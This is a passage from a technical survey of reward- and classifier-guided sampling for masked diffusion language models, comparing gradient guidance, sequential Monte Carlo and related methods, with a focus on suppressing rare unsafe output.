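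The classifier can also steer individual tokens. The sampler puts each possible token in each position, runs the classifier on the result and multiplies the token's probability by p(y | text with that token)^γ. It normalises each position separately, so it can still choose two words that are harmful only in combination. Scoring every token in LLaDA's vocabulary at 100 positions would take about 12.6 million classifier passes per denoising step. Schiff and colleagues tested their methods on DNA, small molecules and images made of discrete tokens, which all have far smaller vocabularies than a language model.

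A low base rate leaves few unsafe examples to learn from and also makes a useless classifier look good. At a base rate of 0.3 per cent, a network that ignores its input and always outputs 0.003 has an average loss of 0.02 nats, so training can reduce the loss only slightly. Masking each unsafe text in many ways produces more training examples, but they all come from the same few texts.

The usual remedy is to add unsafe examples until the classes are balanced. This multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 332 (0.997/0.003), so the trained network assigns a fully masked text a 50 per cent risk. Dividing the predicted odds by 332 corrects this. Without the correction, the sampler will steer strongly away from drafts that carry almost no risk. The added examples must also resemble what the model would write, and toxic comments collected from the web may not.

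### Turning a reward into token probabilities

The estimates so far rank partial texts, but changing the denoiser's output also requires knowing which tokens would raise the reward. Trying every token takes millions of passes, whereas a gradient approximates every token's effect at once. The denoiser gives each token at each position a number called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its odds by e^δ. For example, subtracting 1 from the logit of "stale" lowers its probability from 20 to about 8 per cent. Gradient guidance sets δ to the slope of the reward for that token times a strength γ, which makes tokens that seem to raise the reward more likely.

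Schiff and colleagues use this shortcut for their classifier. They treat each token as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and compute the derivative of log p(y | x_t) with respect to every entry. One forward and one backward pass then replace the 12.6 million passes, but they have to assume that the classifier's log probability changes linearly from one token to another.

Rewards for finished text are also difficult to use because they take actual words as input. If the probability of "stale" rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the sampler usually draws the same word as before and the reward stays the same, but occasionally the word changes and the reward jumps. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so the sampler can't use it to improve the text.

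*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways around this. Both make use of how a reward model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers.

A continuous relaxation gives the reward model the average token embedding at each position, weighted by the denoiser's probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the probabilities, so the score has a usable gradient. But if a position is split between "fresh" and "stale", the average falls between the two words' embeddings. The reward model was not trained on such vectors, so its score for them may mean little.

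The straight-through estimator draws a real word and scores it, but passes the gradient back as if the input had been the average. The reward is now reliable, but the gradient is taken at the drawn word rather than at the average. If the draw is "fresh", the sampler uses the gradient at "fresh" to adjust a distribution that gives "stale" half the probability. This error is zero when the denoiser is certain of the word and grows as its probabilities spread out.

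EntRGi, the method of Tejaswi and colleagues, mixes the two inputs separately at each position:

input = (1 − w) × average embedding + w × embedding of the drawn word, with w = H / log K.

Here K is the vocabulary size, and H is the entropy of the denoiser's probabilities, which is zero when the denoiser is certain and log K when all tokens are equally likely. When the denoiser is confident, the average embedding is close to a real word's embedding, so the method mostly uses the average and its accurate gradient, switching mostly to the drawn word when the denoiser is unsure.

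An even split between two words has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, out of a maximum of about 11, so this weighting sets w to about 0.06. This is awkward for safety because, where the denoiser is evenly split between a harmless word and a harmful one, the reward model's input would be almost exactly the average of the two.

Tejaswi and colleagues tested the methods on Dream with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model. The results below show the best reward among four drafts on prompts from Reward-Bench-2, which cover safety among other skills. Temperature controls how random the draws are, and the outside judge is a separate model that did not guide the sampling.

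| Method | Reward, temperature 0.1 | Reward, temperature 0.7 | Outside judge, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, no gradient | 0.18 | 2.99 | 4.15 |
| Average embedding | 2.19 | 3.95 | 4.22 |
| Straight-through | 2.95 | 3.62 | 4.22 |
| EntRGi | 3.07 | 3.91 | 4.25 |

Best-of-4 does badly at temperature 0.1, probably because its four drafts are nearly identical, and this accounts for most of the large gap there. At 0.7 the gap is about 0.9, and the gradient methods use more compute per draft. The averaged embedding and EntRGi are practically tied at this temperature, given uncertainties of about 0.3, although EntRGi leads on the other two benchmarks. None of these figures measures the rate of harmful output.

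EntRGi can take several gradient steps before each reveal. Beyond four steps, the outside judge's score collapsed, a sign that the sampler had begun to exploit faults in the reward model. EntRGi also needs the denoiser and the reward model to share tokens. In the tests, LLaDA shared only 45 to 55 per cent of its vocabulary with the reward models. The other tokens got no gradient, so a harmful word among them would escape direct guidance.

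Gradient guidance is slow because every step requires a backward pass through the reward model. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) computes the gradient once per step and reuses it for several tokens. It reveals these tokens one at a time, updating the denoiser's probabilities after each, and postpones any token that the updated probabilities no longer support. The updates reduce the risk of revealing words that do not fit together. FastGuide was up to 4.4 times faster than guided decoding one token at a time, with similar quality.

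### Changing the order of the words

In *Reward-Weighted Sampling*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2025) use a reward without its gradient. They aim to make masked models depend less on left-to-right order, not to make them safer. At each step, the sampler fills all gaps with the most probable tokens, scores the whole text and normalises the score. It then multiplies the logits by a factor based on the score and reveals the positions where the denoiser is now most confident.

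Scaling the logits can change which position the sampler reveals first. Suppose one position has two candidates with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, while another has one candidate at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01 each. The sampler reveals the first position first because its top probability is higher. Doubling all logits raises the first position's top probability to 0.60 and the second's to 0.98, so the sampler now reveals the second position first.

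However, multiplying all the logits by one positive factor doesn't change which token is most probable at each position. A harmful word that ranks first stays first until changes in the surrounding words alter the denoiser's prediction. Gwak and colleagues report improvements on several quality measures, but the method gives the denoiser no direct information about which word caused a low score.

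### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Gradient estimates that depend on randomly drawn words are noisy, and GRAS is meant to reduce this noise. It builds on Gradient-Informed Logit Correction (GILC), introduced in *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction*. GILC adds the reward's gradient to the denoiser's logits but skips the backward pass through the denoiser, which saves compute and avoids unstable gradients.

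For a reward with a gradient, Kim keeps the drawn token fixed and averages the gradient over many random draws that would have produced the same token. This leaves the expected gradient unchanged and can only reduce its variance. For a reward without a gradient, such as a yes/no filter, the sampler draws n completions and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. It then raises the logits of tokens from completions that scored above that average and lowers those from completions that scored below it. Neither change requires more denoiser passes.

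Like averaging over completions, the version for yes/no rewards gives no signal when all n sampled completions are safe. Each reward then equals the average of the others, so the correction is zero. If a draft's predicted completions are unsafe 5 per cent of the time, ten draws will all be safe about 60 per cent of the time.

GRAS also runs several drafts together and resamples them according to how much their predicted reward has just improved. It divides the improvements by their standard deviation across drafts, so that selection is equally strong at every step and for any reward scale. Kim, who renamed the method VGAS in a later version, tested it on DNA, proteins and small molecules. Adding the components one at a time gave these median rewards:

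| | DNA (enhancer activity) | Protein (stability) |
|---|---|---|
| GILC | 6.21 | 0.64 |
| With the less noisy gradient | 6.35 | 0.70 |
| With ordinary resampling | 6.84 | 0.85 |
| With rescaled resampling | 7.33 | 1.29 |

Unsteered DNA sequences scored 0.18, and a model fine-tuned on the reward scored 5.61. Most of the gain on DNA therefore came from the basic gradient, and noise reduction added little. A predictor that was not used to guide the sampling accepted 99 per cent of the final DNA sequences, which makes it less likely that the method merely exploited its reward.

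Kim did not test the rescaling on text, and it looks risky for safety. Suppose all the drafts are harmless, but half improve slightly more than the other half. After rescaling, the two groups differ by two standard deviations, however small the actual difference. With the default setting, the sampler then favours the better group by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. A slightly better sequence is worth having in enhancer design, but when nearly all drafts are safe, the sampler would select text based on tiny differences in a classifier's confidence.

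### Why the gradient vanishes when unsafe text is rare

Even a perfect, noise-free gradient is small on ordinary prompts. Take a reward of −1 for unsafe text and 0 for safe text, and let u be the probability that the current draft ends unsafe. Its value is

V = (1 − u) + u e^(−λ) = 1 − cu, where c = 1 − e^(−λ).

At the position that the sampler fills next, let q_k be the probability of token k and u_k the risk of an unsafe ending after that token, so that u is the sum of q_k u_k over all tokens. Raising the logit of token k makes it more likely and all other tokens less likely, which changes u at the rate q_k(u_k − u). The gradient is therefore

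∂ log V / ∂(logit of k) = −c q_k (u_k − u) / (1 − cu).

The gradient has the right sign, since it makes tokens that are riskier than average less likely. But q_k u_k is one term of the sum u, and u_k is at most 1, so q_k(u_k − u) cannot exceed u(1 − u). The same reasoning applied to safe endings gives the same limit for tokens that are safer than average. Since c is below 1, c(1 − u)/(1 − cu) is also below 1, so the gradient is smaller in magnitude than u for any value of λ. At u = 0.003, adding the gradient to a logit changes that token's odds by less than 0.3 per cent.

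This is appropriate on average, because there is little to correct. But the gradient is a poor guide when a single unlikely token is dangerous. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.001 and leads to unsafe text 90 per cent of the time. At λ = 3, the ideal step subtracts 1.9 from its logit, which cuts its odds by a factor of about seven. The gradient subtracts about 0.0009, over 2,000 times less, mainly because it is multiplied by q_k, the token's probability.

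The shortcut of Schiff and colleagues takes the slope with respect to the classifier's input instead, so q_k drops out, but the slope is still small. Most classifiers compute an internal score s and turn it into a probability, p(unsafe) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slope of log p(safe) is then −p(unsafe) times the slope of s. If the risk is 0.003, a token that raises s by 8 would raise the risk to 0.9 and lower log p(safe) by 2.3. The straight-line estimate of that fall is 0.003 × 8 = 0.024, about a hundredth of the true value.

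Steering towards toxicity does not have this problem. The slope of log p(unsafe) is p(safe) times the slope of s, which at this base rate is 332 times larger in magnitude than the slope of log p(safe). Reversing its sign would give a safety sampler a strong gradient, but it would also bring back the bad reward scale, which gives harmless texts very different rewards.

Waiting for finished text before computing the gradient doesn't help either. *DDNO* criticises step-by-step guidance as short-sighted and instead carries the gradient from the finished text back through the whole denoising run to adjust the starting noise. If the finished text is clearly safe, log p(safe) is nearly flat, so almost no gradient reaches the starting noise.

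On a provocative prompt with a 60 per cent risk, the gradient with respect to a logit can reach about 0.5 at λ = 3. This is nearly 200 times the maximum at a risk of 0.3 per cent. Gradient guidance may therefore do well in tests built from provocative prompts and still fail to stop one dangerous token in an otherwise ordinary answer.

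## Running several drafts and resampling them

Gradient guidance works on one draft at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) carries several drafts, or particles, through denoising together, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so an ordinary classifier can supply the reward. Statisticians use SMC to simulate rare events, and researchers have tested it on language models for a similar purpose. In the toxicity experiments below, the reward favours toxic text, so a high toxic rate counts as success.

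### One step of FK steering

Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman–Kac (FK) steering, after a family of formulas that reweight random paths. It starts with N fully masked drafts and repeats three operations:

1. Propose. The base model takes its ordinary step on each draft.
2. Weight. The sampler estimates the value of each new draft and divides it by the estimate for the draft it came from.
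3. Resample. The sampler draws N drafts with replacement, each with probability proportional to its weight.

As with the ideal step, the intermediate values cancel over a full run, leaving exp(λr) times a constant. With enough particles, the finished drafts therefore follow the tilted distribution even if the intermediate estimates are poor, though poor estimates require more particles.

For example, a sampler could run four drafts with a reward of −1 for unsafe text and λ = 3, using the true risk that each draft will end unsafe.

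| Draft | Risk before → after the step | Value before → after | Weight | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% → 10% | 0.81 → 0.90 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 1.36 |
| B | 20% → 20% | 0.81 → 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.21 |
| C | 20% → 90% | 0.81 → 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| D | 5% → 5% | 0.95 → 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.21 |

D is the safest draft, but A has the largest weight. Earlier rounds of resampling already counted D's low risk in its favor, and the ratio prevents the sampler from counting it again.

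The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

ESS = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

It equals 4 if the four shares are equal and 1 if one draft holds everything. Here it is 3.3. A value close to 1 indicates weight degeneracy, where most of the sampler's computation goes into drafts whose shares are near zero.

The resampling step might draw A, A, B and D, which removes C. Four draws miss C 80 per cent of the time, but they also miss A, the draft with the largest weight, 19 per cent of the time. On average 2.5 of the four drafts survive, compared with 2.7 if all the weights were equal, so most of the loss is due to chance rather than the reward.

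When eight drafts of equal weight are resampled after every step, chance losses leave all eight descended from one draft after only about a dozen steps. Copies share every token revealed so far, and an ordinary masked model can't change those tokens, so the eight finished texts of a 50-step run would share most of their words. Practitioners therefore often resample only at fixed intervals or when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/2. Singhal and colleagues resample every 20 steps when they steer MDLM.

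They also try weights other than the ratio. Their "max" rule weights a draft by its highest score so far and corrects for this at the last step, so the product of the weights is still exp(λr). On image prompts, it gave better scores than the ratio but less variety. It would be a bad choice for avoiding toxicity because most drafts look safe at the start and get the highest possible score, so their maximum never changes. Draft C would keep its full weight until the final step.

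### FK steering towards toxicity

Singhal and colleagues used MDLM to generate twenty 50-token continuations for each of 15 openings, and repeated this with three random seeds. They set λ to 10 and returned the highest-scoring draft from each run. They then evaluated the results with a second toxicity classifier that was not used for steering.

| Sampler | Toxic, steering classifier | Toxic, second classifier |
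|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best-of-4 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| FK steering, 4 particles, 4 completions scored per draft | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| FK steering, 4 particles, 16 completions | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| FK steering, 8 particles, 4 completions | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| FK steering, 8 particles, 16 completions | 64.7% | 51.7% |

The figure in the last row is slightly lower than the 69.7 per cent quoted earlier for the same method. FK steering makes toxic text about 200 times as common when measured with the steering classifier, but only about 27 times as common when measured with the second. Most of that difference arises because the two classifiers' unsteered rates differ by a factor of six. Ratios to the baseline are unreliable because it contains so few toxic texts. The large gap between resampling and best-of-N holds for both classifiers.

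### Trying several next steps for each draft

FK steering proposes one next state per draft without using the reward. If few next states lead towards the wanted text, a handful of drafts may include none of them, and resampling can't add any because it only copies existing drafts.

Soft value-based decoding (SVDD), proposed by Xiner Li and colleagues in 2024, draws several candidates for a draft's next state, estimates their values and keeps one. Choosing in proportion to value would reproduce the ideal step if the values were exact and the candidates unlimited. With few candidates, the choice is biased, and the sampler cannot replace a draft whose candidates are all poor. Singhal and colleagues describe SVDD as keeping the highest-scoring candidate and continuing from copies of it, which favours the reward without limit and reduces variety. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues add that it suffers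 from weight degeneracy over many steps.

Nested SMC applies SVDD's choice among candidates to each draft in a population, then resamples the drafts. For each of the N drafts, the sampler draws M candidates, weights each one by its value divided by the value of the draft it came from, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The average of the M weights becomes the draft's weight in that resampling.

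Suppose a draft with 20 per cent risk has four candidates, with risks of 5, 10, 25 and 40 per cent. At λ = 3 their weights are 1.18, 1.12, 0.94 and 0.77. The sampler picks the safest with probability 0.29 and the riskiest with probability 0.19. The average weight is 1, because the candidates' average risk equals the parent's. In general, a draft's value is the average value of its possible next states, so with good estimates and enough candidates, nesting reduces weight degeneracy by keeping all the outer weights close to 1.

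The fully adapted form computes these averages for every draft before it resamples. If the sampler then selects a draft twice, that draft can contribute two different candidates, so the two copies can differ immediately.

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues also found an error in an algorithm labelled "nested SMC" in a 2025 tutorial by Uehara and colleagues. The algorithm weights each candidate by its value but doesn't divide by the parent's value. This doesn't affect the choice among one parent's candidates, since they all share the same denominator, but when parents compete, a draft gets credit for its whole value again at every step.

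Leaving out the division gives the wrong probabilities in the "stale fish" example, where flagged text has weight 0.1. When the sampler fills one gap at a time, the values after "fresh" and "stale" are 1 and 0.55. "Stale bread" is harmless and should have the same final weight as "fresh bread", but it gets 0.55 × 1 because the penalty for the risk of "stale fish" never cancels. Its probability falls from the correct 11 per cent to about 6 per cent, and adding particles doesn't fix this. In a run of 50 steps, the sampler could apply such a penalty dozens of times.

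With eight drafts, eight candidates and four completions per value estimate, the faulty weights gave a toxic rate of 20 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent for the correct weights. With four candidates, the faulty weights gave 3 per cent. Repeated credit probably makes the sampler commit to whichever draft looks best in the first few steps, when the estimates are least reliable.

### The nested SMC experiment

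Yadala Chanchu and colleagues steered MDLM towards toxicity with λ = 10 and 50 denoising steps, resampling after every step. They generated 10 continuations for each of 15 openings, or 150 per setting. With four drafts, eight candidates per draft and four completions per estimate, the toxic rate was 39 per cent for nested SMC and 40 per cent for the fully adapted form. Ordinary SMC reached 25 per cent, best-of-N 2.2 per cent and the unsteered model 0.3 per cent.

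With 150 texts, each of the three SMC rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The increase from 25 to 39 per cent is therefore probably real, but the difference between 39 and 40 per cent is too small to distinguish from chance.

The two lowest rates are hard to reconcile with a sample of 150, in which a single toxic text would give a rate of 0.67 per cent. These two rates and three of the perplexities (a measure of how poorly another language model predicts a text) exactly match Singhal and colleagues' figures, so Yadala Chanchu and colleagues probably took them from there. If so, the comparison with best-of-N is between two experiments with different numbers of denoising steps.

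The next table shows results for different numbers of drafts (N) and completions per value estimate (K). The nested methods use M = 8 candidates. Each cell gives the toxic rate according to the steering classifier, then the second classifier.

| | K = 4 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| SMC, N = 4 | 25% / 19% | 31% / 36% |
| Nested, N = 4 | 39% / 31% | 45% / 40% |
| Fully adapted, N = 4 | 40% / 39% | 45% / 43% |
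| SMC, N = 8 | 57% / 48% | 67% / 59% |
| Nested, N = 8 | 70% / 56% | 74% / 59% |
| Fully adapted, N = 8 | 68% / 60% | 74% / 59% |

The number of drafts matters most. Doubling it raises ordinary SMC from 25 to 57 per cent, a larger gain than nesting gives at N = 4. More completions also help. Nesting adds nothing with eight drafts and 16 completions, as measured by the second classifier.

Adding candidates helps up to a point. With eight drafts and K = 4, nested SMC's rate rises from 57 per cent with one candidate (which is ordinary SMC) to 71 per cent with eight candidates, and stays there up to 32. The fully adapted form peaks at 74 per cent with 16 candidates. At 32 candidates its rate is still 71 per cent by the steering classifier, but the rate by the second classifier falls from 66 to 51 per cent, possibly because the sampler has begun to exploit the steering classifier's mistakes. The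 results are noisy, though. Nested SMC with eight drafts, four candidates and K = 4 is listed at 59 per cent in one of the paper's tables and 70 per cent in another.

Longer texts are harder to steer. The next results all use N = 8, M = 8 and K = 4 but differ in how many tokens of the continuation the reward covers.

| Tokens scored | SMC | Nested | Fully adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 68% |
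| 100 | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| 300 | 29% | 30% | 47% |

When most of a long text is still masked, the estimates are poor predictors of how it will end. At 300 tokens, nested SMC loses its advantage over ordinary SMC, while the fully adapted form's lead grows from 11 to 18 percentage points, perhaps because its copies separate sooner. The rates for 50 tokens match those in the previous table, so the 39 and 40 per cent results probably apply to 50 scored tokens, although the standard continuation was 100 tokens long.

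### What nesting costs

Yadala Chanchu and colleagues count only the denoiser's passes, treating N drafts as N passes per step with or without nesting. Drawing extra candidates adds no passes, because the sampler draws them all from one set of token probabilities, but scoring them takes extra computation. With N = 4, M = 8 and K = 4, the sampler scores 128 completions per step, or 6,400 per run, compared with 800 per run for ordinary SMC.

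Whether this matters depends on the classifier. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Language Models with Particle Gibbs Sampling* (Dang, Han and colleagues, 2025) counts one call to a toxicity classifier as one pass of MDLM, which has about 170 million parameters. The table below compares the methods on the assumption that every call takes that much compute. The last column gives the chance that independent drafts using the same compute would include at least one toxic text, if each is toxic with probability 0.3 per cent.

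| Method (K = 4) | Evaluations per run | Toxic rate | Independent drafts for the same compute | Chance that they include a toxic one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMC, 4 drafts | 1,000 | 25% | 20 | 6% |
| SMC, 8 drafts | 2,000 | 57% | 39 | 11% |
| Nested, 4 drafts, 8 candidates | 6,600 | 39% | 129 | 32% |

Ordinary SMC keeps a large advantage over independent drafts, but nested SMC with four drafts loses most of that advantage. It also does worse than ordinary SMC with eight drafts while using over three times the compute. The comparison is more favorable to nested SMC on a model like LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, because a small classifier adds relatively little compute.

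The candidates reveal different tokens, so properly estimating each one's value takes a separate denoiser pass, for a total of N × M passes per step. Reusing the parent's probabilities avoids the extra passes but ignores how the new tokens change the rest of the text.

### Building the reward into the proposal

A sampler can also make better drafts before resampling. In *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting*, Ou, Pani and Li (2025) replace the base model's step p with a proposal q that already favours high-reward states. To keep the target distribution unchanged, they multiply each draft's weight by p(next state | draft) / q(next state | draft). If q makes a next state three times as likely as p does, the weight of a draft that moves to that state is divided by three.

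Their first proposal adds the reward's gradient to the token probabilities, much like gradient guidance of a single draft. Both methods assume that the reward changes linearly from one token to another, but in this one the weights correct some of the resulting mistakes.

The second proposal is a trained network. An ideal proposal would give all drafts equal weights, so Ou and colleagues train the network to make the log weights vary as little as possible. They generate runs, compute the log weight at each step, subtract a learned average and reduce the square of the difference.

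They tested both on MDLM with 100-token continuations, 100 denoising steps and 300 runs per method, again steering towards toxicity.

| Drafts | Method | Toxic | Toxic, second classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsteered | 0.8% | 5.2% | 121 |
| 1 | Gradient proposal | 58.0% | 58.3% | 217 |
| 1 | Learned proposal | 63.7% | 75.7% | 132 |
| 8 | Best-of-8 | 6.3% | 16.7% | 127 |
| 8 | SMC with base-model proposals | 26.7% | 40.0% | 132 |
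| 8 | SMC with gradient proposals | 95.0% | 86.3% | 132 |
| 8 | SMC with learned proposals | 100.0% | 99.7% | 148 |

A single draft with the gradient proposal is toxic more than twice as often as the output of ordinary SMC with eight drafts, but it also reads much worse, with a perplexity of 217. Resampling eight such drafts lowers the perplexity to 132 and raises the toxic rate to 95 per cent, so here the weights mainly reverse the loss of fluency that the gradient causes.

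The learned proposal reaches 100 per cent but loses variety: distinct words make up 44 per cent of all words instead of 56. It also has to be retrained for each new reward, which removes much of the convenience of steering.

These gains would not carry over to a safety reward on ordinary prompts, because the gradient of log p(safe) is close to zero there, so the gradient proposal would be almost identical to the base model's step.

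### Resampling at fewer steps

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Informed Schedule Trimming for Accelerated Sequential Monte Carlo Guidance in Discrete Diffusion*, ask which steps need the reward. Using it only at the last step would be correct with infinitely many drafts, but with eight, the sampler is just picking among eight finished texts. If only one has a high reward, the sampler ends up with eight copies of it.

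The VISTA method first runs full guidance a few times and records the average value of the drafts at each step. It then picks a fixed number of steps to guide, so that the drafts stay close to the distribution they would have under full guidance. The true gap between the two distributions can't be computed, so VISTA minimises an upper bound on it. The bound is small when drafts already have a high value at the last guided step, because they are then less likely to stray before the next one.

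Kim and colleagues steered MDLM towards toxicity with eight drafts and gradient proposals, starting from a base rate of 0.8 per cent. Guiding 15 of the 100 steps instead of all of them cut the time per run from 204 to 38 seconds, while the share of drafts that were both toxic and distinct fell from 100 to 99 per cent. The number of denoiser passes stayed the same, so the whole reduction came from fewer classifier calls and gradient computations. The standard for "distinct" is lenient, since two texts need only differ by more than 5 per cent of their characters.

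Guiding less often can even improve the results. In a protein task with 32 drafts, guidance at all 128 steps produced an average of 9.0 distinct valid sequences per run, while guidance at VISTA's 16 steps produced 14.2. Kim and colleagues suggest that resampling too often reduces variety, which is consistent with the four-draft example, where drafts were lost by chance.

### Going back over a draft

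All of these samplers pass through the text once. If every draft reveals a bad token early, no amount of resampling will remove it.

PG-DLM, the method of Dang and colleagues, starts by generating one complete run from the base model and storing every intermediate state as a reference. It then makes several passes of SMC with k drafts, one of which must follow the reference and can't be dropped. The best draft of each pass becomes the reference for the next, so the next pass can't lose it by bad luck. PG-DLM belongs to a family called particle Gibbs samplers, which converge to the target as the number of passes grows. However, the standard proof assumes that the sampler draws the new reference at random in proportion to weight, while PG-DLM as printed takes the draft with the highest weight.

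In tests on 50-token continuations with toxicity as the reward, PG-DLM beat FK steering at every compute budget except the smallest. One unit of budget is the compute needed to generate one ordinary draft.

| Model and method | 4 units | 16 units | 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, best-of-N | 1.9% | 11.4% | 33.8% |
| MDLM, FK steering | 3.8% | 39.8% | 86.1% |
| MDLM, PG-DLM | 1.4% | 91.1% | 98.1% |
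| LLaDA, best-of-N | 2.4% | 9.0% | 29.2% |
| LLaDA, FK steering | 9.0% | 43.2% | 80.9% |
| LLaDA, PG-DLM | 8.3% | 48.3% | 89.1% |

Without steering, the rates were 0.9 per cent for MDLM and 0.8 per cent for LLaDA. On 512-token texts from MDLM, PG-DLM reached 61 per cent with 16 units, twice the rate of FK steering.

Every PG-DLM result in the table uses a single pass, so repeated passes can't explain these gains. A single pass is ordinary SMC with one protected draft, and protecting a draft can hardly explain a jump from 39.8 to 91.1 per cent by itself. PG-DLM also scores drafts by filling the gaps with the most probable tokens, whereas FK steering draws them at random. Dang and colleagues found that using the most probable tokens gave better results for the same compute, and this probably accounts for much of the difference. For a fixed amount of sampling, more passes improved results slightly,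 from 96.3 per cent with one pass of 64 drafts to 97.6 per cent with four passes of 16. Adding passes also kept the text natural, while adding drafts made it less so.

Dang and colleagues also report that the effective sample size at the end of a run was close to its maximum, 60 out of 64 after one pass, and take this as evidence of convergence. This is weak evidence, because identical copies have identical rewards, so 64 copies of one text would give an effective sample size of 64.

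IterRef, from Lee and colleagues, repairs drafts during the run. Before moving on, it repeatedly masks and denoises an unfinished draft, guided by the reward, so it can change a token that would otherwise be fixed. MDM-VGB also uses the reward to guide remasking. In the "stale fish" example, the draft has a value of 0.55 with "stale" in place and 0.91 with that word masked again, so comparing the two values favors removing it. Remasking suits safety better than copying does, because the sampler can repair one risky draft without running seven others. Dang and colleagues' results also support remasking, since PG-DLM did better with Wang and colleagues' remasking sampler than with MDLM's usual one.

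### How the advantage depends on rarity

Dang and colleagues used the same methods for two other rewards, positive sentiment and grammatical acceptability. MDLM produces positive or grammatically acceptable text far more often than toxic text. At a budget of 16 units, the share of outputs with the rewarded property was as follows.

| Rewarded property | Unsteered | Best-of-N | FK steering | PG-DLM |
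|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 0.9% | 11.4% | 39.8% | 91.1% |
| Positive | 10.0% | 79.9% | 91.3% | 96.2% |
| Grammatical | 27.0% | 96.9% | 79.0% | 97.3% |

Resampling does much better than best-of-N when the wanted text is rare, and modestly better at a base rate of 10 per cent. At 27 per cent, best-of-N beats FK steering and does about as well as PG-DLM. The budget probably overstates the compute that resampling needs, because it counts a classifier call at every step, while the sampler resamples only at every twentieth. But even with a budget of 64 units, FK steering produced grammatical text 87.1 per cent of the time, less often than best-of-N with 16.

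A likely reason is that resampling relies on unreliable estimates and reduces variety, while best-of-N keeps all its drafts and scores only finished text. Non-toxic text, the goal of a safety filter, makes up over 99 per cent of MDLM's output, a much larger share than the most common property in the table.

### Steering away from rare toxicity

If each draft is unsafe with probability 0.3 per cent, eight independent drafts are all safe in 97.6 per cent of runs. In those runs, a yes/no reward with its sign reversed gives every draft the same weight, so choosing one at random has the same result as generating a single draft but takes eight times the compute.

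The other 2.4 per cent of runs benefit because they usually contain one unsafe draft and seven safe ones to replace it. Over 1,000 requests, the sampler generates 7,000 extra drafts and avoids about three unsafe texts, or roughly 2,300 extra drafts for each unsafe text avoided. A system that instead checks a single finished draft, and generates another only if the classifier flags the first, needs about one extra draft per unsafe text avoided.

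Resampling during the run makes the results slightly worse. Most value estimates will be exactly 1, so their weights are equal and the sampler discards drafts by chance. Resampling only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold prevents this, but it can also leave unsafe drafts in place. If one of eight drafts is certain to end unsafe and λ = 3, the effective sample size is still 7.1. It falls below a threshold of 4 only when at least five drafts are certain to end unsafe. The single unsafe draft therefore stays until the end, when its low weight gives it a 0.7 per cent chance of selection. The output is safe enough, but the sampler has used an eighth of its compute on a draft it could have abandoned.

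A graded reward gives the drafts different weights even when all are safe, and the effect depends on its scale. Suppose eight harmless drafts have toxic probabilities between 0.001 and 0.2 per cent according to the classifier, and the lowest is half the next lowest. At λ = 10:

- With the reward −log p(toxic), the lowest-scoring draft outweighs the next by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The effective sample size is 1.0, and resampling produces eight copies of whichever draft the classifier likes best. This is severe weight degeneracy on a prompt where nothing was wrong.
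- With the reward log p(safe), the weights differ by at most 2 per cent. The effective sample size is 8.0, and the sampler leaves the drafts alone.

The second reward still changes when a draft becomes risky. A draft with a 5 per cent probability of being toxic keeps 60 per cent of its weight, and one with a 20 per cent probability keeps 11 per cent, whereas a yes/no label might not change until the probability reached 50 per cent. The sampler can therefore drop a worsening draft earlier. It will also drop some harmless drafts, such as a news report that quotes an insult, because classifiers often give such text a higher toxicity score.

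Most requests don't need this protection, so running a fixed number of drafts wastes compute. Singhal and colleagues suggest varying the number of particles during a run as future work. A safety version could start with one draft and add others only when its estimated risk rises. The new drafts would have to branch from a state saved before the risk appeared, because copies of the current draft would contain the same risky tokens.

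For prompts that nearly always lead to unsafe text, however, safe text is the rare kind, so the experiments that steer towards toxicity become relevant. They suggest that eight resampled drafts would produce a safe answer far more often than eight independent ones. This assumes that the classifier can identify which of several mostly harmful drafts is closest to being safe. In the toxicity experiments, it instead ranked mostly harmless drafts by how close they were to toxic.

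## Fine-tuning the model instead

Fine-tuning moves the extra compute of steering into training, and it can produce the same tilted distribution. Reinforcement learning on a reward usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model, and the optimum is the tilted distribution with λ = 1/β. This optimum is harder to reach for diffusion models than for left-to-right models, because the probability a diffusion model assigns to a text is hard to compute.

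### Why the probability of a text is hard to compute

A left-to-right model can compute the probability of "They sell fresh bread at the corner shop" in one forward pass, by multiplying eight next-word probabilities. A masked diffusion model could generate the same sentence in 40,320 different orders, even when it reveals one word at a time. Summing the probabilities of these orders exactly takes 255 denoiser passes, one for each possible set of masked positions. A 100-token text would take about 10³⁰ passes.

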